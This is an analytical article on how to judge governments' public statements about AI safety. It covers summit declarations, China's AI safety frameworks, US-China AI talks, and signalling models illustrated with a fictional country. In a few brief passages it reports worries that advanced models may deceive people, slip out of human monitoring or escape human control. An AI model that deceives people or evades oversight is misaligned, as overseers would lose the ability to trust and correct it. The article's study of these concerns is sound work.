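# Signaling, safety-washing and denial in states' public statements on AI safety

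## What states say about AI safety, and why it is hard to check

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Until 2023 it was mostly a subject for researchers and a few companies. Since then governments have made it a regular part of diplomacy. They sign declarations at summits, publish national frameworks, collect promises from companies, and issue their own accounts of what their leaders agreed in private.

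A statement here means any public text or speech on AI safety by a state, or by a firm with close ties to one, whether it contains a promise, a claim of fact or a denial. A pledge is a statement that promises future conduct. The relevant conduct mostly takes place out of public view, in company data centres, military staffs and classified test programmes, so readers often have very little evidence to check a statement against.

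### Kinds of statement

Eighty-nine countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact in February 2026. According to DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), it contained principles on shared benefits, national sovereignty and wider access to AI, but no specific commitments on enforceable safety standards. This is probably because delegations negotiate summit declarations together, and a text that so many parties can endorse tends to include only what none of them objects to.

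A leader can give a speech without anyone else's consent. In autumn 2025, Xi Jinping told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting that AI should evolve in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction". *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, highlighted the line. Few governments would object to it, but in China lower-ranking officials take up such language and build on it.

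On 14 September 2026 the Chinese standards committee TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version of the national framework in three years. The state news agency Xinhua's notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presented the series as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in 2023, and credited the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, with guiding the work. The framework classifies risks and recommends countermeasures, but it is not binding. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps of regulation. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said regulators can use the new version as a yardstick for companies even though it is not law.

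Companies also make pledges that governments announce as policy, so these pledges have two senders. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the American standards agency, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. A presidential order in June added a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence.

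After two governments meet, they usually publish separate accounts rather than a signed joint communiqué. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) listed, as item seven, a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House reported that the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses only "AI". Accounts of the leaders' May meeting in Beijing also differed. The American fact sheet recorded agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm, as Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) noted. An agreement that only one government reports is less certain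 than one that both report.

A public denial is a government's statement that an allegation is false. Intelligence officers also use "denial" to mean keeping others from observing the truth. In September 2026 a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade went viral, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic repeated their calls for a slowdown coordinated with China. President Trump called such concerns a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

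Trump's word is an outright denial. Guo's comes close, but he attacked the alarm without saying whether the danger was real. The same day, TC260's drafters wrote in the preface to Framework 3.0 that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape human control. Guo's statement and the preface need not contradict each other. Many in China saw the slowdown proposal as an American attempt to keep a lead, and a spokesperson can reject the proposal while a standards committee takes the risk seriously. But anyone who read only one of the two texts would have misunderstood the Chinese position.

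### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

- November 2023, Bletchley Park, England. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and China both signed.
- May 2024, Seoul. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration; twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement. China took part in the ministers' session and did not sign. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges on severe risks.
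- February 2025, Paris. About sixty countries, China among them, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused.
- February 2026, New Delhi. Eighty-nine countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration.
- May 2026, Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reported.
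- July 2026, Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal, at a conference that Xi attended for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In June the United States and thirty-four other nations had signed a joint statement of their own in Washington, on AI and economic growth.
- September 2026, Washington. The two governments announced the AI dialogue's next round and the incident channel, in separate texts. The Chinese one ran to a page and was "light on details", in the words of ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).
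- November 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. American officials afterwards reported an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI.

Refusals in this record are more informative than signatures, though not always in the way one would guess. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris statement. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions of national security, as quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Vice-President JD Vance had come to Paris to argue for faster development and lighter rules. Britain wanted more from the document and the United States wanted less, a difference that a list of signatories would not show.

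No one at the AI summits has the standing job of following up on the previous year's promises. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the series still runs on informal arrangements, with an ad hoc secretariat and agendas set by each host, although governments have already named hosts through 2028.

### Firms with a state behind them

A state-linked firm is a company or laboratory that a state owns, funds, directs or closely supervises. The strength of the link affects how much an outsider can learn about the government from the firm's statements.

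Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is about as closely tied to a government as a laboratory can be, because the emirate created it through its own research council and funds it. Shanghai AI Laboratory is nearly as close, since the city's government has backed it from its founding in 2020. G42, also in Abu Dhabi, has outside shareholders, including Microsoft, but its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, so its tie to the state is as much personal as financial. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and raised capital from private investors and local-government funds, which gives the state a stake but not clear control. DeepSeek began in 2023 with money from a private hedge fund, and its link to the state was at first mainly supervision, because Chinese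 companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their services with the Cyberspace Administration.

Zhipu, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute all signed the Seoul commitments, but their signatures mean different things. The institute's pledge is close to a pledge by the government of Abu Dhabi. Zhipu made its pledge as a company, knowing that officials were watching, and outsiders can learn little from it about what Chinese military laboratories do.

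The American government can also influence AI developers, although private shareholders own them. According to Tanner and colleagues, a national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. This puts pressure on what suppliers can promise in public, though far less than state ownership would.

### One word for safety and security

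Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". On the cover of Framework 3.0, it appears as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the name of the issuing committee, where it follows the word for "network".

The ambiguity continues inside the document. The drafters open their principles with a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of *anquan*, a formula that Chinese diplomats have long used for security between states, and then call for equal weight on development and *anquan*. One of the principles that follow concerns preventing loss of control over AI, which any Western safety researcher would recognise. An official who promises *anquan* in a speech may therefore mean protection from runaway models, hackers or politically unwelcome content, and listeners cannot tell which from the word alone. An English translator has to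 choose between "safety" and "security", and a reader of the translation may credit the speaker with a worry about AI that he never had, or miss one that he did. It helps to check which risks the text lists.

English usage has been changing too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security. To reduce confusion, scholars at the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have compiled a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in parallel, last updated in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

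### Sincere, fulfilled, true

People who argue about whether to believe a government's statement are often asking different questions, such as whether the speaker meant it, whether the government did what it promised, or whether the facts were as described.

Suppose that the science minister of Norland, a fictional country, announces, "Our national laboratory's new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and we will let foreign experts test it this year." She believes the laboratory's test results and intends to invite the experts. In the autumn, the security service refuses them visas. The next year, biologists find that the model does give useful help with building such a weapon if the user persists a little. The minister was sincere, but her claim about the model was false and her government did not keep the pledge.

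In a different case, the minister makes the same statement, but she has never looked at the test results and does not intend to let any foreigner in. A trading partner then makes the inspection a condition of selling chips to Norland. The experts arrive and find the model harmless. The minister was insincere, but her government kept the pledge and the claim was true.

Checking whether a statement was sincere requires evidence of what the speaker believed and intended at the time. Checking whether a pledge was kept requires evidence of later conduct, and checking whether a claim about a model is true requires evidence about the model. A state may therefore break a pledge it made sincerely, or make an accurate claim in bad faith.

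Real cases are often ambiguous. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. One could call that a reversal, or as easily say that he kept his word, because neither measure limits any model.

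The Shenzhen understanding is even harder to check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions of this kind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He was both describing what happened at a meeting and reporting a pledge about armed forces. It is plausible that the leaders found a common line on military use. Trump said the two would "do some joint guardrails", though the short Chinese record adds little detail (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Xi called for human control of AI at the meeting, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). There is almost no evidence for judging the pledge itself. Neither side has explained how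 it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and an outsider cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely clicked to approve it.

### Why read statements at all

Analysts can seldom ignore a state's statements and judge a secret AI programme by conduct alone. Unlike a missile silo, which satellites can photograph, a training run looks from outside much like any other heavy use of a data centre, and safety test results are stored on a server, out of view. Even the American process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" is classified. Officials face a similar difficulty inside their own governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) concludes that neither Washington nor Beijing yet has an institution that combines the technical capacity to evaluate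 models with authority over national security.

Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the US and China held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years after May 2024. Scholars continued to meet unofficially, but for much of that time published texts were among the few official sources each side had on the other's thinking.

Statements also give some evidence to readers who don't trust the state that issued them. Officials have to work to agree on wording, so a change between versions can mark a change in what they worry about or are willing to admit. Wen compared the three Chinese frameworks and saw a move from risks inside the model in 2024, to effects on jobs and ethics in 2025, to AI agents that act in the physical world in 2026. This shows outsiders which risks the drafters had come to regard as worth naming, though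 it doesn't establish that any Chinese laboratory has changed its practice. It also gives regulators and foreign governments a dated text to quote back later.

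## Cheap talk and the audiences it is meant for

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, nobody can check it and it binds no one. Most public statements on AI safety come close to that. A minister gives up nothing by announcing that her country has its models under control, and foreigners cannot walk into the laboratory to check. Such statements can still carry information. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a listener can learn something even from a speaker who would like to mislead him, and that how much he can learn depends on how far apart their interests are.

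### Crawford and Sobel's model

Suppose that the safety of Norland's AI programme is a number from 0 (reckless) to 1 (as safe as anyone knows how to make it). Norland, the fictional country whose minister promised to admit foreign testers, knows the number. A trading partner does not, and before Norland says anything it regards every value as equally likely, so its best guess is 0.5. The partner wants an accurate estimate because it must decide how far to let Norland's systems into its own banks and power grid. Norland wants the estimate to exceed the truth by a fixed amount, b, which economists call the bias. It does not want the partner to think the programme perfect whatever the truth is, because a partner that trusted a dangerous system completely might have an accident that also harmed Norland. The partner knows b.

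If b = 0.1 and the partner believes whatever figure Norland gives, Norland reports 0.6 when its programme is at 0.5. The partner anticipates this and subtracts 0.1, so Norland reports 0.7. The partner then subtracts 0.2, and soon it can learn nothing from the figures.

Vaguer messages can hold up. Give Norland two of them, "we have serious problems" and "we are in reasonable shape", and let x be the point on the scale where it switches from one to the other. A partner that hears of serious problems will guess the middle of the lower range, x/2. If it hears the reassurance, it will guess the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. Norland has no reason to cheat if, at the switching point itself, it likes the two guesses equally well. Its preferred guess there is x + b, so x + b has to lie exactly halfway between them:

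x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], and therefore x = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the threshold between the two messages is 0.3. The partner guesses 0.15 if Norland admits to problems and 0.65 if it offers reassurance. If Norland is at 0.2, it wants the partner to guess 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits to problems. If it is at 0.35, it wants a guess of 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it offers reassurance. The partner can therefore believe both messages, as long as it reads each as a range.

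A third message would need a smaller bias. The indifference condition makes each range 4b wider than the one below it. Three ranges therefore have widths w, w + 4b and w + 8b, which fit into a scale of length 1 only if b is below 1/12, or about 0.083. Two ranges fit only if b is below 0.25. If b is 0.25 or more, Norland can say nothing credible, and the partner does best to keep its estimate at 0.5. The last column below gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the partner's estimate.

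| Bias b | Most messages that can be credible | Dividing lines | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | none | 0.29 |

These are upper limits because, whatever the bias, the partner may ignore everything Norland says. Norland then has no reason to choose its words with care, so the partner is right to ignore them.

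The ranges are also unequal. At b = 0.1 the admission covers less than a third of the scale and lowers the partner's estimate from 0.5 to 0.15, while the reassurance covers the rest and raises it only to 0.65. So when a government wants to look safe, a reader should give its criticism of its own programme more weight than its praise.

Real listeners do not know b, the speaker's bias. A government might also want listeners to hold the highest possible estimate of safety, whatever the truth. It would then always choose the reassuring message, and that message should not change anyone's beliefs. Listeners have to guess at the speaker's interest, and they usually start by asking whom the speaker is trying to please.

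### Two audiences and a reputation

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons worked out in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) what happens when a speaker has to give two listeners the same message. Suppose Norland's national laboratory can say either that its model is under control or that it is dangerous. With foreign buyers, claiming control gains the laboratory 2 points more than saying the model is dangerous, whether or not the claim is true. With the officials at home who fund its safeguards, the laboratory gains 1 point if the claim is true and loses 5 if it is false, because the officials then cut safeguard money that it badly needs.

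In a private letter to the buyers, the laboratory would claim control whether or not it had it, so the buyers should ignore the letter. In a private memo to the officials, it would tell the truth. If it instead makes one public statement that both groups read, a true claim of control gains it 3 points and a false one loses it 3, so it tells the truth and the buyers can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this discipline. If the foreign contracts are worth 6 points instead of 2, a false public claim gains the laboratory 1 point overall. It then claims control whether or not it has it, and even the officials at home learn nothing from the statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because the buyers' presence makes unreliable a message that the officials could have trusted in private.

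Speakers also meet the same listeners again. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that states in military disputes mostly speak honestly, because a state caught bluffing will not be believed the next time. Roughly, a lie is worth telling only if the gain exceeds the chance of discovery times the loss of future credibility. If the gain is 2 and the loss 10, a one-in-five chance of discovery is enough to keep the speaker honest. Rivals discover a military bluff fairly soon, because they can see whether the troops move. A lapse in a secret AI programme may stay hidden for years, so concern for reputation gives much less reason to trust what states say about such programmes.

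*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes how a speaker who plans to deceive has good reason to be truthful about small things until a large deception is worthwhile. A clean record is therefore consistent with both honesty and planned deception. This is why analysts look for costly signals, which are statements or acts that an insincere sender would not find worth imitating. Most of what Chinese officials have published on AI safety does not obviously qualify, so readers have to treat it as cheap talk.

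### Xi in Shanghai

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech on open innovation, risk, exchange between civilisations and global governance. On risk, he said in the official English version that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would always remain under human control.

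The speech is the first of twelve entries in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that MIRI published the same month. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit whose staff think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and who campaign for an international agreement to stop its development. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI concludes that China has been consistently willing to engage since at least 2017.

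The list shows that China's statements have been consistent, and it refutes the claim that Chinese leaders have never mentioned loss of control. But the seven entries that concern the government itself all come from settings with a foreign audience: Davos, the Security Council, a meeting with President Biden, two Shanghai conferences with foreign guests, the Bletchley summit, and a governance initiative that Xi unveiled before Belt and Road partner countries. An official who fears runaway AI would say these things in these places, but so would one who wants AI rules made at the United Nations, where China has more friends than in the American-led groups, or one who enjoys the contrast with Washington. Nine years of repetition don't show which of these motives is at work, because officials can repeat such statements as easily as they first made them.

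Two days before the speech, Xinhua prepared its Chinese readers for the conference with an article, *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* ("The world urgently needs a better system of AI governance"). In it, Zhang (2026) moves from the dangers of hallucination and misuse to what China contributes. Zhang reports that DoorDash, Siemens and Airbnb have turned to Chinese models and that Chinese models now get more traffic than American ones on a large routing platform, and writes that China's conduct shows the bearing of a responsible major power. The article combines governance and market share in one argument about China's standing. Raising that standing among readers at home looks like a motive for talking about safety.

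### Trust abroad as a stated aim

The motive is explicit in an official commentary published with the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. According to the commentary, the framework serves to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepares the way for Chinese AI to expand globally. The translation is by China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. The commentary is one of the "expert interpretations" that Chinese regulators often publish with important documents, in which invited specialists explain the text to companies and local officials.

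China Media Project compared this with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed a stronger international position as AI's main benefit, ahead of security and growth. MIRI dates China's willingness to engage from the same plan. China Media Project concluded that an image appealing to foreigners worried about AI safety may serve the government in ways that run counter to safety, and that Chinese scientists' sincere convictions are weak evidence of the government's priorities.

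The sentence has some of the force of an admission, since someone writing for Chinese companies has less reason to hide a commercial purpose than someone speaking at Davos. But the framework is voluntary, so a specialist who wants managers to follow it has to give them a reason. The one they are most likely to accept is that it will help them sell abroad, whatever the drafters had in mind. Foreign readers were given a different emphasis. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an English-language article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, introduced the same framework as a response to growing risks that officials had drafted with research organisations and leading companies.

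The framework's content also matters. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found in it a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The concern about open-source abuse is awkward for China, because Chinese companies are offering open models to the world and promotional material would be unlikely to dwell on their criminal uses. By Crawford and Sobel's reasoning, such a passage deserves more weight than any number of assurances.

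The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) also has an outward-facing design. It opened in February 2025 beside the Paris AI summit, and its representatives have described it, in English, as China's version of an AI safety institute. The British and American institutes test models, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, concludes that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in international discussions. It found few signs that CnAISDA would take on work at home. In 2024 the Party's leadership had called for an "AI safety supervision system", which many observers took as a hint that China would create a safety institute to test advanced models at home.

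*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by the same researchers in AI Frontiers later in 2025, reported that CnAISDA had no staff of its own, no budget and no Chinese-language website, the last a striking omission for a national institute. Its founding document, launched in Paris, called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Some of the strongest language on the subject from any Chinese body with government backing therefore first appeared at a foreign summit.

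CnAISDA seems to be more than a show of concern. Singer and colleagues think the government probably supported it mainly to take part in global discussions, but they also judged that the experts who run it "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risk. Other evidence supports that judgment. A small group of Chinese scientists was already worried in the late 2010s. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, two years before CnAISDA existed. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Several member institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, run their own safety tests, although the quality of the tests is not always clear. The word "network" in CnAISDA's Chinese name describes it better than "institute".

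### An essay for Party readers

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan (Qing, 2026). Officials read *Qiushi* to learn which formulas the Party currently favours, so the essay had a very different audience from a speech at Davos. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, that in an intelligence explosion AI may develop goals at odds with human expectations, and that there may even be risks that threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, as jacquesthibs reported. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely to mean a burst of progress.

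The passage is one sentence in a long essay. It closes a paragraph on deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay then blames unnamed "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and says the resulting distrust has stalled cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Its proposals are mild compared with the danger it describes, and they don't include slowing down. It proposes that countries develop monitoring technology, draw red lines, leave room for industrial experiments, and begin working together on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

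jacquesthibs noted that some may take the essay as the journal's own view and see no shift in policy. There are fair grounds for that. The byline comes without any office, and Party publications have a long habit of running commentary by their own staff under pen names. When a senior official writes for *Qiushi*, readers know it. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published a long signed article there on the threats facing China, as the consultancy Trivium China (2026) reported. The essay also describes Xi's July speech as the fundamental guide, which is what a journal's editors would be expected to write, and the sentence on human survival goes further than anything MIRI could quote from Xi, who spoke of loss of control.

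On 13 September Chen published another essay, listing six principal risks from AI. One was a threat to the security of the political regime, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Social stability came first, with deepfakes and influence operations as the danger, and cyber threats came second. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, pointed out that human extinction was not on the list. A minister responsible for state security will naturally put the state first, so the omission isn't a denial. Still, the author who did include extinction holds no office, unlike Chen.

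On 27 November, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?") reprinted the part of the essay that describes the dangers, including the sentence on human survival, but left out the proposals. The reprint makes it unlikely that the sentence was one writer's slip, but it doesn't show whether anyone above the editors holds the same view.

The essay also reaches readers abroad, because *Qiushi* publishes its articles on an open website and foreign specialists read them closely. This one came out three days before Xi received Trump in Shenzhen, where the two discussed human involvement in military decisions. The timing may only reflect the publication schedule, but *Qiushi*'s editors today know that people in Washington read the journal.

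### American appeals in Chinese eyes

In September 2026, Beijing had to judge whether someone else's safety talk was sincere. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to "pace the frontier". *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes its central demand, that companies slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. It also quotes the essay's proposals for outside evaluators inside the leading companies, common standards among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who seldom agree with Amodei, agreed with him on this.

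Amodei said that the plan would require cooperation with China. He also said that he wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", and he continued to support export controls on advanced chips. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) reported that some analysts regard those controls as a slowdown that Washington has already imposed on China alone. In the article, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it sees AI as a core part of its sovereignty and has spent years closing the gap.

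As quoted in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's reply put "fearmongering" next to "confrontation and vicious competition". The pairing suggests that Beijing objected to the picture of AI as a race between democracy and authoritarianism at least as much as to the claim that AI is dangerous. Lim's reading was that Beijing wants an equal place among the countries setting the standards.

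Chinese media had meanwhile been passing the American warnings on to readers quite straightforwardly. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translated report from the Party-run Global Times on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Guancha, a Shanghai news site with a nationalist reputation, went further in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"), a long and respectful account of an essay by Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no laboratory has solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced models. According to the headline, an alien mind was being born and might slip out of control.

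Other Chinese reactions were more relaxed. Doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which attributes part of the calm to confidence in strict state control. Its reporter, Lily Kuo, imagined Beijing handling a rogue system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. Someone who believes that will see a request to slow down as a request to give something up for no reason.

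Many Chinese readers accepted the danger, or at least found it worth printing, but rejected the remedy. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in The News International, thought there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei's worries and the Chinese government's.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that everyone follows tends to freeze the ranking, and the company or country in front gives up less than those catching up. From a Chinese point of view, Amodei's interest in the listener's belief, his b, is therefore large. His sentence about keeping the democracies' lead was probably necessary to get a hearing in Washington, where the president was calling such fears a hoax, but it made the appeal much harder to accept in Beijing. This is the two-audience problem that Farrell and Gibbons describe. The Chinese commentary on trust had the same problem abroad,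 where its reason for Chinese companies to cooperate became, in translation, a reason for foreigners to doubt the framework.

None of this shows that Amodei was insincere. He could believe that AI might kill everyone and also want his own side to be ahead. He ran a private company and had no authority to speak for the United States, but readers in Beijing may not have paid much attention to that distinction.

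### Speaking to foreigners and meaning it

The audience of a speech is only weak evidence of whether the government behind it is sincere. A model trained in one country can do damage in another, so a government that truly feared loss of control would have to persuade its rivals, and would send people to Davos and the Security Council to do it. A government that only wanted the credit would send them too. Some Western readers nonetheless conclude that a Chinese text is insincere because it was written for foreigners, and some Chinese readers dismiss American appeals for cooperation for the same reason. That inference would work only if people who were sincerely worried about AI talked mostly to their own side.

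The shortcut also treats a state as one person with one motive. The officials who approved CnAISDA probably wanted China included in international discussions, while the scientists who represent it there have worried about AI safety for years. It is not clear which group's motives should count as China's. The two groups can also influence each other. Singer and colleagues trace how Chinese participation in the Bletchley summit, and Chinese signatures on an international statement about extinction risk, made AI safety a respectable policy subject inside China. On their account, talk that began in front of foreign audiences helped create a domestic constituency for AI safety.

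A commercial motive is also weaker evidence against a safety claim than it seems. An airline maintains its engines because it wants passengers to trust it. Wanting trust gives a company a reason to look safe, and where customers can find out the truth, it also gives the company a reason to be safe. The existence of a commercial motive doesn't settle whether foreign customers can find out the truth about Chinese models, or whether Chinese companies have kept the safety pledges they signed.

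Statements to a domestic audience are not always candid either. Zhang's article, written for Chinese readers, was mostly about the risks of AI and the gaps in global governance, but its section on China offered praise and no criticism.

A more useful test is whether officials make the same claim to different audiences. They have done this with loss of control. Xi raised it before foreign guests in July, the standards committee TC260 wrote it into Framework 3.0 in September for companies and regulators at home, and in November Qing repeated Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word to Party readers. The claim that AI threatens human survival has weaker official support. It appears in *Qiushi* without the backing of an office, and it is missing from Chen's list. Before that, it appeared mainly among scientists and in CnAISDA's launch document in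 Paris. Chinese officials who deal with AI probably do worry about losing control of it, but the leadership probably has not adopted the stronger claim.

American statements are no more consistent across audiences. Trump spoke of a "hoax" in September to his own public, and of "joint guardrails" in November after a meeting with Xi. The two statements may be compatible, since a president can think the idea of extinction by AI absurd and still want rules for AI in weapons, but a Chinese official reading both could reasonably wonder which audience had heard the president's real opinion.

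A match between the Chinese and English versions is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the Party controls its press and can easily print the same sentence in both languages.

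## Costly signals: statements that are expensive to fake

Printing a sentence in a second language costs a government almost nothing. Economists have worked out when to believe a message that does cost something. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that an employer can infer ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able students find degrees easier to earn. Scholars of international relations applied the argument to threats and promises between states.

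### When a signal separates senders

Suppose Norland's trading partner will open its market to Norland's AI systems if the partner believes Norland's national laboratory is careful. Access is worth 10 to Norland whether or not the belief is correct. To persuade the partner, Norland can invite foreign inspectors to live at the laboratory. A sincere government would lose 4 in staff time and trade secrets. An insincere one would lose 15, because it must first move its dangerous projects to a hidden site.

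The sincere government comes out 6 ahead if it invites the inspectors, and the insincere one would end up 5 behind. Only the sincere government sends an invitation, so the partner can believe it. The signal separates the two senders when

cost to the sincere sender < gain from being believed < cost to the insincere sender.

Either half of the condition can fail. If inspection cost the sincere government 12, it would keep quiet as well, and the partner would be wrong to treat its silence as a sign of insincerity. If the costs were 4 and 15 as before but the partner's market were worth 20, the sincere government would gain 16 by inviting inspectors and the insincere one would gain 5. Both would invite them, and the partner would learn nothing from the invitation, even though the inspections themselves had not changed.

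The partner can respond by asking for more, such as inspectors living at twice as many sites. That might double the costs to 8 for a sincere Norland and 30 for an insincere one, so with a gain of 20, only a sincere Norland would accept. Any demand between about 1.3 and 5 times the original would work, but the partner should ask for little more than the minimum, since the cost a sincere Norland bears to persuade others is a loss. If the original costs were 4 and 5, however, the demand would have to be between four and five times the original, and a partner that slightly misjudged the gain would misread the signal.

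The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, proposed a worldwide system of rewards for people who expose false claims about AI, for example by revealing a secret data centre or a military that ignores its own rule on human control. The rewards would make lying riskier for governments, while honest ones would lose almost nothing. Brundage cited as a precedent the bounty that American securities regulators pay for reports of fraud. He conceded that such a system might encourage people to invent violations or leak secrets, and might put them in danger. That danger is greatest where the security services are strongest, so the bounty would probably work worst against the governments that outsiders find hardest to assess.

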